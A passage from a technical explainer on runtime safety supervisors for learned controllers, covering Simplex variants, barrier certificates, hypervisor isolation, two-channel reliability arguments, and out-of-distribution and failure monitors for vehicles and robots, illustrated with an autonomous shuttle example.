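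When somebody pushed the pendulum hard, the network drove it towards instability. The supervisor switched to the fallback controller, which steadied the pendulum, and the network then resumed control. This shows that the mechanism works, but it doesn't provide a failure rate.

The supervisor also lacks the one-step-ahead prediction that a full guarantee needs. It calculates the index only for the current state, so one bad command could carry the pendulum out of the ellipsoid, and even out of the true recoverable region, before the next check. Nesti and colleagues left the prediction out because time and computing resources were limited, the ellipsoid was much smaller than the true region, and the problem never occurred in their experiments. They also sampled states on the ellipsoid's boundary in simulation while varying the model's parameters by 5 percent. The fallback controller recovered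 from every sampled state, but they acknowledge that sampling cannot give an absolute guarantee.

### Driving a rover along a corridor

In their second experiment, Nesti and colleagues used a rover with a camera and a lidar. A network had to steer it along a corridor about 20 metres long, with a left and a right turn, to a printed code on the far wall. Equations that cover everything a rover might encounter are difficult to write, so the supervisor used three zones based on the distance to the nearest obstacle. It limited the speed to 1.5 metres per second in the outer zone and 1 metre per second in the middle zone. In the inner zone, it stopped the rover until a person allowed it to continue.

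| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Normal run, with the network limited to 1 metre per second | Reached the end without a safety stop |
| Drive towards a wall or obstacle at about 3 metres per second | Stopped before hitting it |
| Cardboard box thrown in front of the rover | Triggered a stop within one lidar period of 100 milliseconds |
| Simulated attack that doubled the network's speed commands | Limited the speed several times and reached the end without a stop |

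The side zones were smaller than the front zone because the corridor was only about 2 metres wide and larger zones would have caused many needless stops. Nesti and colleagues considered them sufficient partly because the network couldn't command more than 1 metre per second. This reasoning relies on a limit in the network, which the supervisor is designed to treat as untrusted, and the simulated attack removed that limit. The rover still completed the course, but one successful run is weak evidence that the side zones are large enough at the higher speed.

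### Memory, timing and operating systems

A supervisor offers little protection if a crash in the network's software also stops the supervisor. Networks typically run on large software frameworks and a general-purpose operating system such as Linux, which can have many faults and security vulnerabilities. Their timing is also unpredictable because developers optimize the hardware and frameworks for average speed rather than worst-case delay. If the shuttle's supervisor runs a tenth of a second late at 25 km/h, the shuttle travels another 0.7 metres before it can brake.

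The learned controller can be isolated from the software that supervises it by running them on two computers. Nesti and colleagues instead ran both on one chip and separated them with a hypervisor, which divides a computer into several virtual ones. In their pendulum system, the neural network ran under Linux on three processor cores. The fallback controller and the monitor ran on a separate core, with their own memory and a small real-time operating system, which is designed to finish tasks by fixed deadlines. Only this trusted side could read the sensors or drive the motor.

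Separating memory prevents the network's software from overwriting the supervisor's data, but the two sides can still slow each other down by competing for the chip's shared cache and memory connection. So the hypervisor divides the cache and reserves part of the memory bandwidth for each side. In the rover, the two sides communicated through a pair of one-way buffers, so the network could write its commands but not alter the lidar data. More than 99 percent of test messages made the round trip within 10 microseconds.

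The rover's trusted side was more complex than the pendulum's. It needed drivers for the lidar and motors, so it also ran Linux, though without internet access, and a widely used robotics framework that sometimes behaved unexpectedly. This much code is difficult to verify. The chip and the hypervisor are also possible common causes of failure, since a fault in either could stop both controllers at once.

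### What to verify beforehand and what to compute live

Variants of Simplex differ in how much engineers have to prove before the system runs.

| Method | Prepared or verified beforehand | Computed live |
|---|---|---|
| Barrier certificate | A function that proves the fallback controller is safe | The function's value one step ahead |
| Neural Simplex | The fallback controller and the switching rules | The next state, and updates to the network |
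| Live reachability analysis | A model of the vehicle and a map | All the states it could reach in a short time |
| Black-Box Simplex | The checking software, a model and an initial safe plan | The safety of each complete backup plan |
| Safety filter | A limit on safe commands | The safe command closest to the proposed one |

A barrier certificate is a function h of the state that is negative in every unsafe state and cannot become negative while the fallback controller is in control. For the shuttle and a stationary obstacle, engineers could use h = d − v²/(2a), where d is the distance to the obstacle, v the speed and a the braking deceleration. During braking, both terms shrink at v metres per second, so h stays constant. A shuttle that starts braking when h is 0.7 metres stops 0.7 metres before the obstacle.

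*A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture with Application to Microgrids* (Damare, Roy and colleagues, 2022) derives the switching rule from this function, h. The supervisor uses the current rates of change to predict h one step ahead, subtracts the largest possible prediction error, and switches if the result is zero or less. It also switches if the system might leave the range of states for which this error limit holds.

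They tested the rule on a simulated microgrid, a small power network with its own generators, using a deliberately faulty controller that kept raising the voltage of the solar panels. On average, the supervisor switched after 127.4 steps, about 9 milliseconds before the voltage would have become unsafe at 130.2 steps, so the rule interfered very little. The proof depends on an accurate model of the system, but a later version, *A Barrier Certificate-Based Simplex Architecture for Systems With Approximate and Hybrid Dynamics*, works with an approximate model if engineers know how large its error can be.

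Neural Simplex adds retraining. While the fallback controller is in charge, the network continues to output commands, and a training program penalizes it for any that would have caused a switch. After about 71,000 such updates, Phan and colleagues tested the rover's network alone from 1,000 starting points. Runs with a command that would have triggered the supervisor fell from 100 to 8, and runs that reached the target rose from 865 to 970. A proof of this kind still holds after retraining because it covers any command the network might output, whereas retraining the shuttle's driver would undermine test results based on its old mistakes.

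In live reachability analysis, the supervisor calculates boxes that enclose every state the vehicle could reach. Musau and colleagues used this method on a one-tenth-scale racing car. If a box touches a wall or an obstacle, the fallback controller takes over, and the network's proposed commands must be safe for 1.25 seconds before it regains control. The algorithm produces large boxes quickly and tightens them if time allows, so an interrupted calculation is more cautious but still valid. The calculation also has to look far enough ahead. The shuttle takes 2.3 seconds to stop, so finding no collision in the next second doesn't show that it can still avoid a later one.

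*The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) presents a design that doesn't require a verified fallback controller. The fallback controller produces a complete plan that begins with the learned controller's command. For the shuttle, the plan might be to follow the proposed path for a tenth of a second, then brake to a stop. The supervisor simulates the whole plan. If the plan is safe, the supervisor stores it and carries out the first command. If the plan is unsafe or the check takes too long, the supervisor continues with the last plan it stored. As long as the first plan is safe and the check is correct, a safe plan is always available.

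Mehmood and colleagues tested Black-Box Simplex on simulated F-16 aircraft flying towards each other across a circle. The fallback was a set of neural networks designed for encounters between two aircraft. With three aircraft and the networks alone, two aircraft passed within 175 feet of each other. Black-Box Simplex kept the three at least 1,602 feet apart, above the required 1,500. With fifteen aircraft, the minimum separation was 1,500.5 feet. The simulation ran about 55 times faster than real time for one aircraft, but would run less than four times faster if a single processor simulated all fifteen in turn, so the computing time needed for live checking can become a limit.

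Safety filters avoid an abrupt switch by changing a command as little as possible. With a barrier function, the filter chooses the command u that minimizes

‖u − u_learned‖²

while keeping h from falling through zero. If the learned driver asks for 20 km/h and the fastest safe speed is 17, the filter sends 17. Mehmood and colleagues warn that the calculation may fail to find a safe command at some step, which would leave the system unprotected, whereas Black-Box Simplex would still have a stored plan.

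A filter can also hide mistakes during training. Phan and colleagues trained networks to balance a pole while a filter replaced bad commands with good ones. When tested without the filter, these networks produced an unrecoverable command in all 1,000 runs. Networks penalized for bad commands during training produced none.

### The aviation standard for runtime assurance

ASTM F3269 applies the same idea to aircraft. The standards body ASTM International published it in 2017 for unmanned aircraft and widened it to aircraft systems generally in 2021. It describes a safety monitor, a switch, one or more recovery functions, and a complex function that developers cannot fully assure. An input manager checks the data that the monitor uses.

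Developers have to assure the protective parts to the level the hazard requires, while the complex function can have weaker evidence. This resembles the split in ISO 26262 between a strictly developed supervisor and a learned driver without special safety measures. The standard provides a structure, but developers still have to work out where the recoverable region ends for their own aircraft.

### A simple channel that may be perfect

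Littlewood and the computer scientist John Rushby show in *Reasoning about the Reliability of Diverse Two-Channel Systems in Which One Channel Is "Possibly Perfect"* (2012) that joint failures are easier to assess if the second channel is very simple. If a program is simple enough, thorough analysis can support the claim that it will never fail in use. Assessors can then judge how likely the claim is to be false.

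Let p_A be the probability that the complex channel A fails on a random demand, and p_B the probability that the simple channel B is imperfect, meaning that it would fail on at least one possible demand. The system can fail only if A fails and B is imperfect. Whether B is perfect doesn't depend on which demand occurs, so the two probabilities can be multiplied:

P(system fails) ≤ p_A × p_B.

The result is an upper limit because it assumes that an imperfect B always fails when A does. If the shuttle's learned channel misses one obstacle in a thousand, and there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the simple channel is imperfect, the chance that the shuttle misses an obstacle is at most one in a million. With two complex channels that share a tenth of their misses, the chance is about one in ten thousand.

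The argument requires that either channel alone can make the system safe. It also treats p_A and p_B as known, whereas assessors only have beliefs about them, and the same doubt may affect both. For example, both channels may rest on a wrong requirement. Littlewood and Rushby therefore add a probability C for such shared doubts and assume the worst in that case, which gives

C + (1 − C) × P_A × P_B,

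where P_A and P_B are the assessors' estimates if no shared doubt applies. Even if C is only 1 in 100,000, the shuttle's limit rises from 1 to 11 missed obstacles per million.

An imperfect supervisor can also cause a separate problem by braking hard when the learned controller is working correctly. Littlewood and Rushby extend their analysis to such unwanted actions. In the shuttle, an unnecessary emergency stop could throw a standing passenger to the floor.

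The strict meaning of "perfect" also limits what the shuttle's engineers can claim. If the lidar sometimes fails to detect a person in a dark, wet coat, the supervisor is imperfect even if its code has no mistakes, so p_B is 1 and the formula shows no benefit from the supervisor. The engineers could instead claim that the software is perfect when its measurements are correct, but they would need separate evidence for how often the measurements are wrong.

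### Where the supervisor gets its measurements

Sensors on the pendulum measure both angles directly, so the supervisor has an almost exact measurement of the state. Phan and colleagues likewise assume that their controllers have access to the full state. A road vehicle must infer the positions of other people and objects from sensor data, often with a learned component. If the supervisor relies on the same component and it misses a pedestrian, neither the proposed path nor the supervisor's check will account for that pedestrian.

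Perception Simplex addresses this by giving the supervisor the geometric lidar detector introduced earlier. Bansal and colleagues describe how the detector's guaranteed range determines a maximum safe speed. With the same illustrative values (k = 0.01 and b = 0.1 metres), the detector is guaranteed to find a 15-centimetre-high obstacle only within 5 metres. Even ignoring delays, the shuttle can stop within that distance only from about 20 km/h or less, so at 25 km/h the guarantee would not cover such a low obstacle.

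The geometric detector has no lane information, so it may cause the vehicle to stop for an object beside its path. Synergistic Simplex lets the supervisor use the learned component's lane markings. The supervisor then brakes for an obstacle in the vehicle's lane, releases the accelerator for one in a neighbouring lane, and ignores the rest. Bansal and colleagues compared the designs in a driving simulator by making the learned driver miss a stationary obstacle. They ran each case ten times.

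| System | Collisions with obstacle in lane | Routes completed with obstacle beside lane |
|---|---|---|
| Learned driver alone | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Perception Simplex | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Synergistic Simplex | 0 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

Ten runs without a collision would by themselves be compatible with a collision probability of up to 26 percent per run, at 95 percent confidence. The case for safety therefore depends mainly on the proof behind the detector and on whether its assumptions hold. The proof assumes that the sensors work and that all obstacles are stationary or moving away, so it does not cover a pedestrian who steps in front of the shuttle.

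The proof also limits which learned information the supervisor can use. It can use lane markings if the lane detector and the obstacle detector don't depend on each other's output. It cannot use the output of an earlier step that the learned obstacle detector depends on, because one fault could then cause errors in both the detector and its supervisor.

This definition of independence still allows shared causes. In the experiment, the lane markings and the obstacle detections came from one end-to-end driving model, so fog might affect both. Bansal and colleagues calculate what happens if both fail. Suppose, for illustration, that a lane fault alone makes the vehicle unsafe with probability 0.1, an unprotected obstacle fault does so with probability 0.5, and the lane fault misleads the supervisor with probability 0.5.

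| System when both detectors fail | Probability of unsafe behaviour |
|---|---|
| Learned driver alone | 0.55 |
| Perception Simplex | 0.10 |
| Synergistic Simplex | 0.33 |

Bansal and colleagues accept this higher risk to reduce unnecessary stops, and note that neither design guarantees safety when lane detection fails. Whether this tradeoff is worthwhile depends on how often the two detectors fail together, which their experiments did not measure.

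In Synergistic Simplex, the supervisor can also send information to the learned driver. Before overriding the driver, it sends the obstacle's location and requests a new path. In a separate simulation with a planner that could use this information, the vehicle completed 29 of 39 runs. In the other 10, the planner reacted too late to avoid an emergency stop.

### Safe states and unwritten rules

Every version of Simplex needs a safe state that the fallback controller can reach, and choosing the manoeuvre to reach it is a separate design problem. A car can usually stop, but Mehmood and colleagues suggest that a drone might need to fly to the nearest emergency landing site, and that a group of fast aircraft might circle without crossing each other's paths until people can intervene. Stopping on a railway crossing is dangerous, so the supervisor would have to keep the shuttle off the crossing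 unless it could clear the far side.

Engineers also have to express each danger as a rule that the supervisor can check. "Keep 1.5 metres from anything the lidar detects" is such a rule, but much of driving is harder to express this way. If the road ahead is clear, the shuttle's path passes every distance check even when the learned driver ignores a police officer's signal to wait or mistakes a red light for green.

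Engineers can add rules for traffic lights and hand signals, but the supervisor would then need to recognize those lights and signals, probably with another learned component. Some developers therefore use confidence scores to trigger the switch away from the learned driver when it may be wrong, even if no written rule describes the danger.

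## Confidence and out-of-distribution scores

Suppose the shuttle's learned driver misses a pedestrian whose dark, wet coat also returns few lidar pulses. The proposed path then passes all of the supervisor's checks. *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch, 2026) calls this a silent failure, because the object detector detects nothing on the road and gives no warning.

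The intermediate numbers a network computes from an image can differ between a clear view and a blurred, ambiguous or unfamiliar one, so they may help detect when its output is unreliable. A confidence score condenses some of these numbers into a single value, and the supervisor switches to the fallback controller when this value crosses a threshold. The National Academies recommend that every learned component have its own detector for novel inputs that the component cannot process reliably.

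### Highest class probability and calibration

A network that sorts objects into classes first computes a number z for each class, called a logit. The softmax function then converts the logits into probabilities:

p_k = e^(z_k) / Σ_j e^(z_j).

The simplest confidence score is the highest of these probabilities. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) reports that this score is still competitive with the best newer ones.

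A network can assign a high probability to a wrong answer. Suppose the shuttle's network classifies objects as litter, vehicles or pedestrians, and a child in a carnival costume made of plastic bags is standing in the road. The logits are 6 for litter, 1 for vehicle and 0 for pedestrian. Since e⁶ is about 403.4, the probability of litter is 403.4 / (403.4 + 2.7 + 1), or 99.1 percent. A supervisor that switches to a fallback when the probability is below 90 percent would let the shuttle drive on.

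The probabilities must add up to 100 percent, so nothing is left for "none of these". They also depend only on the differences between the logits. Logits of −4, −9 and −10 give the same 99.1 percent, although they indicate much weaker support for every class. The energy score keeps this information by using the logarithm of the sum in the denominator, which is about 6 for the earlier logits and −4 for these. It would still not help with the costume if plastic bags produce a high logit for litter.

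Engineers also want the probabilities to be calibrated. According to the National Academies, a component is well calibrated if the outputs it gives a probability p are correct with frequency p. If the shuttle's network is well calibrated, it should be right about roughly 990 of every 1,000 objects that it classifies with 99 percent probability. A common correction, temperature scaling, divides the logits by a constant before the softmax. With a constant of 2, the probability of litter in the example falls from 99.1 to 88 percent, which is below the supervisor's threshold.

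Engineers choose the constant by comparing the network's probabilities with its results on separate data. The National Academies found that this takes comparatively little data, but the data must closely resemble what the system will encounter in use. If the shuttle's engineers calibrate the network in clear weather, predictions it makes with 99 percent confidence may be correct much less often in fog.

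Good calibration also doesn't guarantee a useful warning. A network that classifies 90 percent of objects correctly and reports 90 percent confidence in every classification is perfectly calibrated, but the supervisor can't tell from those scores which objects the network got wrong.

### Disagreement within an ensemble

Several networks trained for the same task may disagree when the training data don't settle the answer. To measure this, engineers use entropy, H(p) = −Σ p_k log₂ p_k, which is 0 when one class has all the probability and 1 bit when two classes have half each. The total uncertainty of an ensemble splits into two parts:

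H(average prediction) = average H(individual prediction) + disagreement.

In the following illustrative table, two networks decide whether an object is a pedestrian or litter.

| Probability of "pedestrian" | Total uncertainty (bits) | Uncertainty within each network | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 percent and 50 percent | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 99 percent and 1 percent | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.92 |
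| 1 percent and 1 percent | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0 |

When both networks in the ensemble give a 50 percent probability that an object is a pedestrian, the image itself may be ambiguous, perhaps because a van hides most of the object. More training data wouldn't change that. When one network gives 99 percent and the other gives 1 percent, more data might resolve the disagreement. If the object is a pedestrian and both give 1 percent, the ensemble provides no warning because both networks make the same mistake.

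Li and colleagues also object that the networks disagree less as developers add training data. With enough data, the networks give nearly the same outputs for every input, including objects missing from the training data. In their experiment, which used a statistical approximation instead of separately trained networks, detection of unfamiliar images got worse as the amount of training data grew.

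### Distance from the training data

Other scores measure how far an input lies from the training data. Comparing pixels would be of little use, since a slight turn of the camera changes nearly all of them. Engineers therefore compare features, the numbers that the network computes just before it assigns a class. If e(x) is the list of features for input x, and μ_c is the average list for class c, the Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class is

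d(x) = min_c (e(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (e(x) − μ_c).

The matrix Σ describes how widely the features normally vary, so a deviation counts for more in a feature that normally varies little. If two features vary independently with standard deviations of 1 and 10, a deviation of 5 adds 25 to the distance in the first feature and only 0.25 in the second. A simpler method measures the distance to a nearby training image, such as the fifth nearest.

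An autoencoder doesn't need the driving network's features. It consists of an encoder E, which compresses an image into a short list of numbers, and a decoder D, which tries to restore the image from that list. The score is the reconstruction error:

r(x) = ‖x − D(E(x))‖².

Developers train the autoencoder on ordinary street scenes, so it should reconstruct these well and unfamiliar scenes poorly. But the reconstruction error is a sum over all pixels, so a distant child who occupies 1,000 of two million pixels contributes little to it, while a harmless pile of wet leaves across the road may contribute a lot.

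Hodge and colleagues describe a system for autonomous ships in which one network predicts the ship's next state and an autoencoder checks whether that state is unusual, before the ship reaches it.

### How engineers grade a detector

A detector's detection rate is the share of bad cases in which it raises an alarm, and its false-alarm rate is the share of good cases in which it does so. Lowering the alarm threshold raises both rates. Plotting one rate against the other for every threshold gives a curve, and the area under that curve is the most common measure of a detector's quality. This area equals the probability that a randomly chosen bad case has a higher alarm score than a randomly chosen good one. An area of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

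An area of 0.98 sounds excellent. Suppose that the alarm scores for good and bad images follow two bell curves of equal width, far enough apart to give this area. Different thresholds then give these rates:

| Detection rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|
| 50 percent | 0.2 percent |
| 95 percent | 10 percent |
| 99 percent | 28 percent |
| 99.995 percent | 84 percent |

The last row uses the coverage the supervisor needs to meet the shuttle's budget. A detector that provided this coverage alone would reject most of the good images. Even at 95 percent detection, a shuttle that checks ten paths a second would have about one false alarm a second.

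The area doesn't show this because it averages over all thresholds, including many that no operator could use. Comparing detectors at a fixed false-alarm rate is more informative. Li and colleagues tested 14 image classifiers with thresholds that produced false alarms on 5 percent of familiar images. On average, the highest class probability and similar scores missed more than 60 percent of the unfamiliar images.

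### Unusual inputs, wrong outputs and dangerous actions

Researchers also differ on whether a bad case means an unusual input, a wrong output or a dangerous action, which don't always coincide.

| Situation for the shuttle | Unusual input | Wrong output | Dangerous action |
|---|---|---|---|
| It recognizes a pedestrian in a dinosaur costume and stops | Yes | No | No |
| It misses an ordinary pedestrian on the crossing ahead | No | Yes | Yes |
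| It mistakes a distant litter bin for a post box | No | Yes | No |
| It locates a cyclist correctly but passes her too closely | No | No | Yes |

Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, argued that a monitor's real purpose is to catch wrong outputs and that researchers use unusual inputs only as a substitute. They defined a network's scope as the set of inputs for which its output is correct:

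D_f = {x : f(x) = Ω(x)},

where f(x) is the network's output and Ω(x) the right answer. Retraining the network changes its scope, even if the training data stay the same.

The idea of an unusual input is vague. In one experiment, brightening test photographs lowered a network's accuracy from 93.7 to 80.4 percent, then to 55.2 and 37.9 percent as the brightness increased further. Nobody can say at which step the photographs become out-of-distribution. A detector that rejected every photograph at the 80.4 percent step would discard about four correct outputs for every wrong one.

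Next they measured how much a perfect detector of unusual images would help to catch a network's errors. They could simulate one because they knew which test images came from outside the training distribution. They used two types of network and 27 sets of unusual images, which contained unknown classes, altered photographs or adversarial inputs. A network always misclassifies images from classes it wasn't trained on, so unknown classes are the most favourable case for such a detector. Even there, the perfect detector missed more than 7 percent of the networks' errors in at least half of the experiments, because those errors occurred on ordinary images. It missed a larger share with altered photographs and adversarial inputs.

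On the road, the share of missed errors could be much higher because unusual inputs are rarer there than in these tests. If one input in 1,000 is unusual, and the network gets all of those and 1 percent of ordinary inputs wrong, a perfect detector of unusual inputs would catch only about 9 percent of the errors.

Guérin and colleagues also compared six real monitors. The best at detecting unusual images were not always the best at detecting errors, so a developer who relied on published scores could pick a poor monitor. They concluded that most existing monitors can stay as they are, but that researchers should grade them on the errors they catch. Fitting a monitor without the training images that the network gets wrong also helps. This raised the share of errors that one monitor caught from 75 to 77 percent, without a meaningful increase in needless alarms. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches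 for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) makes the same distinction between detecting unusual images and detecting errors for systems that use cameras to land aircraft.

A wrong output does not always cause a dangerous action. Zimmermann and colleagues come closer to measuring danger by counting only missed people. They trained a monitor on photographs in which an object detector had either found everyone or missed someone. The monitor compares the detector's internal features with a description of the same image from DINO, a general-purpose vision model. It converts both into vectors of 64 numbers and raises an alarm if the vectors point in different directions. Two random 64-number vectors are almost always nearly perpendicular, so meaningless input should also trigger an alarm.

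Without a monitor, the object detector found 64.3 percent of the people in the test photographs. With the monitor's threshold set for a 5 percent false-alarm rate, the detector found 84.5 percent of the people in the photographs that the monitor accepted. Using a nearest-neighbour distance instead gave 65.1 percent, so training the monitor on actual failures helped a great deal. This advantage almost disappeared on drawings, paintings, bad-weather photographs and other images unlike the training data, where the trained monitor averaged 34.2 percent and the nearest-neighbour distance 32.8 percent. On a street, the vehicle would still miss most of the people in the accepted images of this kind. The monitor also treats all missed people alike, whether in front of the vehicle or across a car park.

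### Do these scores measure the wrong thing?

Li and colleagues go further than Guérin and colleagues, arguing that no score calculated from a network trained only on familiar classes can reliably show whether an input falls outside those classes. Training a network only to distinguish cats from dogs doesn't require it to learn what makes an aeroplane different from both.

In one demonstration, a network trained on aeroplanes, cats and trucks classified them correctly 95 percent of the time. Its features for dogs, which were not in the training data, almost entirely overlapped with those for cats, and the Mahalanobis distance separated dogs from the familiar images with an area under the ROC curve of only 0.537.

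Larger networks learn richer features, so Li and colleagues tested how much information those features contain. They trained a simple classifier on examples of both familiar and unfamiliar images, an advantage no real detector has. On a difficult set of unfamiliar images, the area under the ROC curve was still below 0.95, where 1 is perfect separation, even with features from a very large model trained on internet images. No score based on those features could do much better.

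Some of the remaining error came from irrelevant features. When the researchers used the unfamiliar images to choose the most useful features, the area under the Mahalanobis curve rose by more than 10 percentage points on average. But the features that worked best for one set of images made detection worse on others. The shuttle's engineers would have to choose features for objects they don't yet know about.

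Scores based on class probabilities failed in different ways. Photographs that show several objects are familiar, but the network is uncertain about them because they have more than one right label. The scores separated these photographs from unfamiliar images with an area of only about 0.6. They did no better than chance at separating unfamiliar images of striped textures from familiar images.

Li and colleagues then examined the usual remedies:

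- **Training with an extra class.** They trained a network to recognize keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "anything else". It correctly put bottles and cans in the extra class but had trouble with hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines.
- **Training the network to be uncertain.** Developers can show it unfamiliar images and penalize confident outputs. This improved detection on most test sets, but accuracy on altered images of familiar objects fell by over 10 percent. The same treatment could make the shuttle worse at recognizing pedestrians in snow.
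- **Modelling the training data directly.** A model can estimate how probable an input is under the training distribution, but a better estimate may give worse detection.

Li and colleagues illustrate the last result with a simple example. Suppose a familiar measurement varies around 0 and an unfamiliar one around 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. An accurate model of the familiar data gives high out-of-distribution scores to values far below 0, although unfamiliar data rarely fall there. The area under its ROC curve is about 0.86. A badly wrong model centred far below 0 gives scores that rise steadily with the value, and its area is about 0.92. Which model detects unfamiliar data better depends on where those data lie, and the training data don't contain that information.

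The defence of these detectors starts from the safety case, the documented argument that a system is safe. Hodge and colleagues accept that a system may handle an unfamiliar situation safely, but its safety case gives no guarantee outside the design domain. Leaving that domain therefore matters to the shuttle's operator even if the output happens to be right. Hodge and colleagues call out-of-distribution detection a vital part of a "safety-cage architecture", in which other components limit what the learned component can do. The National Academies likewise conclude that systems in open environments must detect novelty, even though no detector is perfect.

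Models trained on a wider range of data may also do better, and Li and colleagues agree that broader training usually helps. Hodge and colleagues cite research in which CLIP, a model trained on images with text, recognized unfamiliar images that closely resembled familiar ones with over 90 percent accuracy, but the researchers had given CLIP the names of the unfamiliar classes.

Some poor results come from faulty tests. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) examines a benchmark whose "unfamiliar" images included a class from the training data. Correcting this raised the area under the ROC curve from 0.326, which is worse than chance, to 0.911. The paper says this complements Li and colleagues' argument, since it also finds a gap between ordinary detectors and those given examples of unfamiliar data.

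These replies justify adding a detector as an extra layer of protection, but they don't address the objection that unfamiliar objects can produce familiar features. Because this can happen, engineers can't claim a very high detection rate.

### Watching a robot over time

A single image may look normal while the behaviour as a whole is going wrong. If a robot repeatedly reaches for a cup and stops just short of it, each camera image resembles one from a successful attempt. Recent detectors for robot policies (learned components that turn camera images into movements) therefore also examine sequences of actions or predict their outcomes.

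*Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) presents Sentinel, which combines two monitors and needs no examples of failure. The first, STAC, checks for erratic behaviour by comparing the policy's successive plans, which are short, overlapping sequences of movements. If one plan has the gripper approach a box from the left and the next has it approach from the right, STAC measures a large difference. A robot can also pursue the wrong course consistently, so the second monitor, a vision-language model that processes images and text, checks whether the task is progressing. The tests included simulated robots that closed boxes and covered objects, and a real robot that tucked in a chair.

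SAFE, which Gu and colleagues introduced in 2025, uses a robot policy's internal features to estimate the risk of failure across many tasks. It learns from both successful and failed runs. One version uses a recurrent network, which carries information forward from earlier steps.

Liu, Qing and colleagues (2026), in *ReAP*, also learn from successes and failures but add a prediction. Their system works as follows:

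1. A detector estimates the current risk from the camera images. Developers train it with a risk of 0 throughout successful runs and a risk that rises steadily from 0 to 1 during failed ones, so nobody has to mark the moment when a failure began.
2. A predictor takes the current images and the proposed movements and estimates what the detector's features will be after those movements.
3. The detector's final stage converts the predicted features into a future risk.
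4. The monitor raises an alarm if either the current or the future risk exceeds its threshold.

The predictor comes closest to checking whether an action is dangerous, since the same scene can be safe for one movement and risky for another. Liu and colleagues showed that it uses the proposed movements by replacing each one with a movement from another run of the same task. The predictor's balanced accuracy, which is the average of the detection rate and the share of successful runs without an alarm, fell from 76.4 to 66.5 percent.

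Liu and colleagues compared ReAP with SAFE and STAC on simulated manipulation tasks. They reported balanced accuracy, the average time of the first alarm (T), and a score that combines timing with false alarms. T is a fraction of the run, and a missed failure counts as 1. The combined score is ((1 − T) + S) / 2, where S is the share of successful runs without an alarm, so the false-alarm and detection rates can be calculated from the published figures. For ReAP with the π0 policy, T is 0.395 and the combined score is 0.780. S is therefore 2 × 0.780 − 0.605 = 0.955, so 4.5 percent of successful runs had false alarms. Balanced accuracy is 0.865, so the detection rate is 2 × 0.865 − 0.955 = 0.775, or 77.5 percent.

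The following table gives rounded results of this calculation for three policies. The SAFE figures are for the version without a recurrent network.

| Policy and test tasks | Detector | Failures detected | False alarms in successful runs | Average first alarm, as share of run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0, LIBERO-10 | STAC | 94% | 79% | 24% |
| π0, LIBERO-10 | SAFE | 84% | 11% | 38% |
| π0, LIBERO-10 | ReAP | 78% | 5% | 40% |
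| π0.5, RoboTwin | STAC | 75% | 64% | 35% |
| π0.5, RoboTwin | SAFE | 55% | 22% | 61% |
| π0.5, RoboTwin | ReAP | 86% | 29% | 31% |
| Fast-WAM, RoboTwin | STAC | 77% | 76% | 27% |
| Fast-WAM, RoboTwin | SAFE | 30% | 18% | 72% |
| Fast-WAM, RoboTwin | ReAP | 66% | 11% | 59% |

STAC's early warnings count for less because it also raised an alarm in most successful runs. A detector that sounded at the start of every run would detect every failure at time zero. But the comparison isn't a fair test of Sentinel as a whole, because it leaves out the progress monitor.

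The results also vary greatly between policies. SAFE detected 84 percent of failures with π0 but only 30 percent with Fast-WAM, and ReAP's false-alarm rate ranged from 5 to 29 percent. A detector's results on one policy are therefore a poor guide to how it performs on another, or perhaps on the same policy after retraining.

On a real robot, ReAP's balanced accuracy was 71 percent for folding cloth, 90 percent for stacking plates and 80 percent for picking up cubes. SAFE's was 69, 89 and 68 percent on the same tasks. Liu and colleagues recorded the alarms without letting them change what the robot did, so the experiment doesn't show how many failures a warning would have prevented. An alarm could come too late to help, such as after the robot had already dropped a plate.

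The time needed to calculate a score matters too. ReAP's detector took about 10 milliseconds, and its predictor added 14 milliseconds to the policy's 67. STAC needed 224 milliseconds in total because it samples the policy repeatedly. The shuttle would travel 1.6 metres in that time at 25 km/h.

### Why a detector's miss rate is hard to establish

Engineers need to know how often a detector misses to judge how much protection it provides. The National Academies describe a paradox in collecting the data to measure this for a detector of novel inputs. If developers can collect examples of a novel object, they will usually want to train the network on them, and the object is then no longer novel.

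Developers can hold back some of these examples and count how many the detector misses. They can also train the detector on more and more kinds of novel objects, plot how its error rate falls and extrapolate the curve. Both estimates assume that the novel objects used are representative of future ones. For that to be true, the training data would have to vary in every important way in which new objects will differ from old ones. According to Finding 3-7 of the National Academies' study, this kind of assumption cannot be checked before deployment.

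Suppose the shuttle's engineers test a detector on 1,000 unfamiliar objects, including animals, prams and unusual vehicles, and it misses none. By the 3/n rule, its miss rate is at most 0.3 percent for objects drawn from the same mixture. But if a tenth of the new objects on the route are of kinds the test didn't include, and the detector misses half of those, its miss rate for new objects on the route is about 5 percent.

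Engineers can more easily test whether a detector recognizes that the shuttle has left its operational design domain, because they can list many of the ways this could happen. The National Academies suggest having independent teams specify and collect the test data. The teams might think of different conditions, such as a flooded street or a broken street lamp.

Hodge and colleagues caution that a detector's accuracy does not measure the safety of the system, although some researchers treat it as if it did. A detector that is right 99 percent of the time can still leave serious hazards in the remaining 1 percent. They also caution that objects with very different meanings can have similar textures or shapes. For example, a child in a grey coat may produce nearly the same features as a concrete bollard. A detector sensitive enough to separate such cases may also react to harmless noise or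 a slight change in the weather.

They also criticize research that examines how unfamiliar data affect the learned component without tracing the effects on the whole system. The shuttle's engineers would need to know what share of the errors missed by the supervisor a score would catch. If dark, wet clothing causes the supervisor to miss 1 percent of the learned driver's dangerous errors, and the score catches 80 percent of those, both will miss 0.2 percent of the dangerous errors. This is over 30 times the illustrative allowance of 6 in 100,000. The 80 percent figure would also come from tests with coats, rain and distances that the engineers chose.

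## Setting the trigger and choosing the fallback

A score protects people only if the supervisor acts on it while the fallback controller can still prevent harm. The supervisor also has to avoid needless stops, which can injure people.

### Missed errors and needless stops

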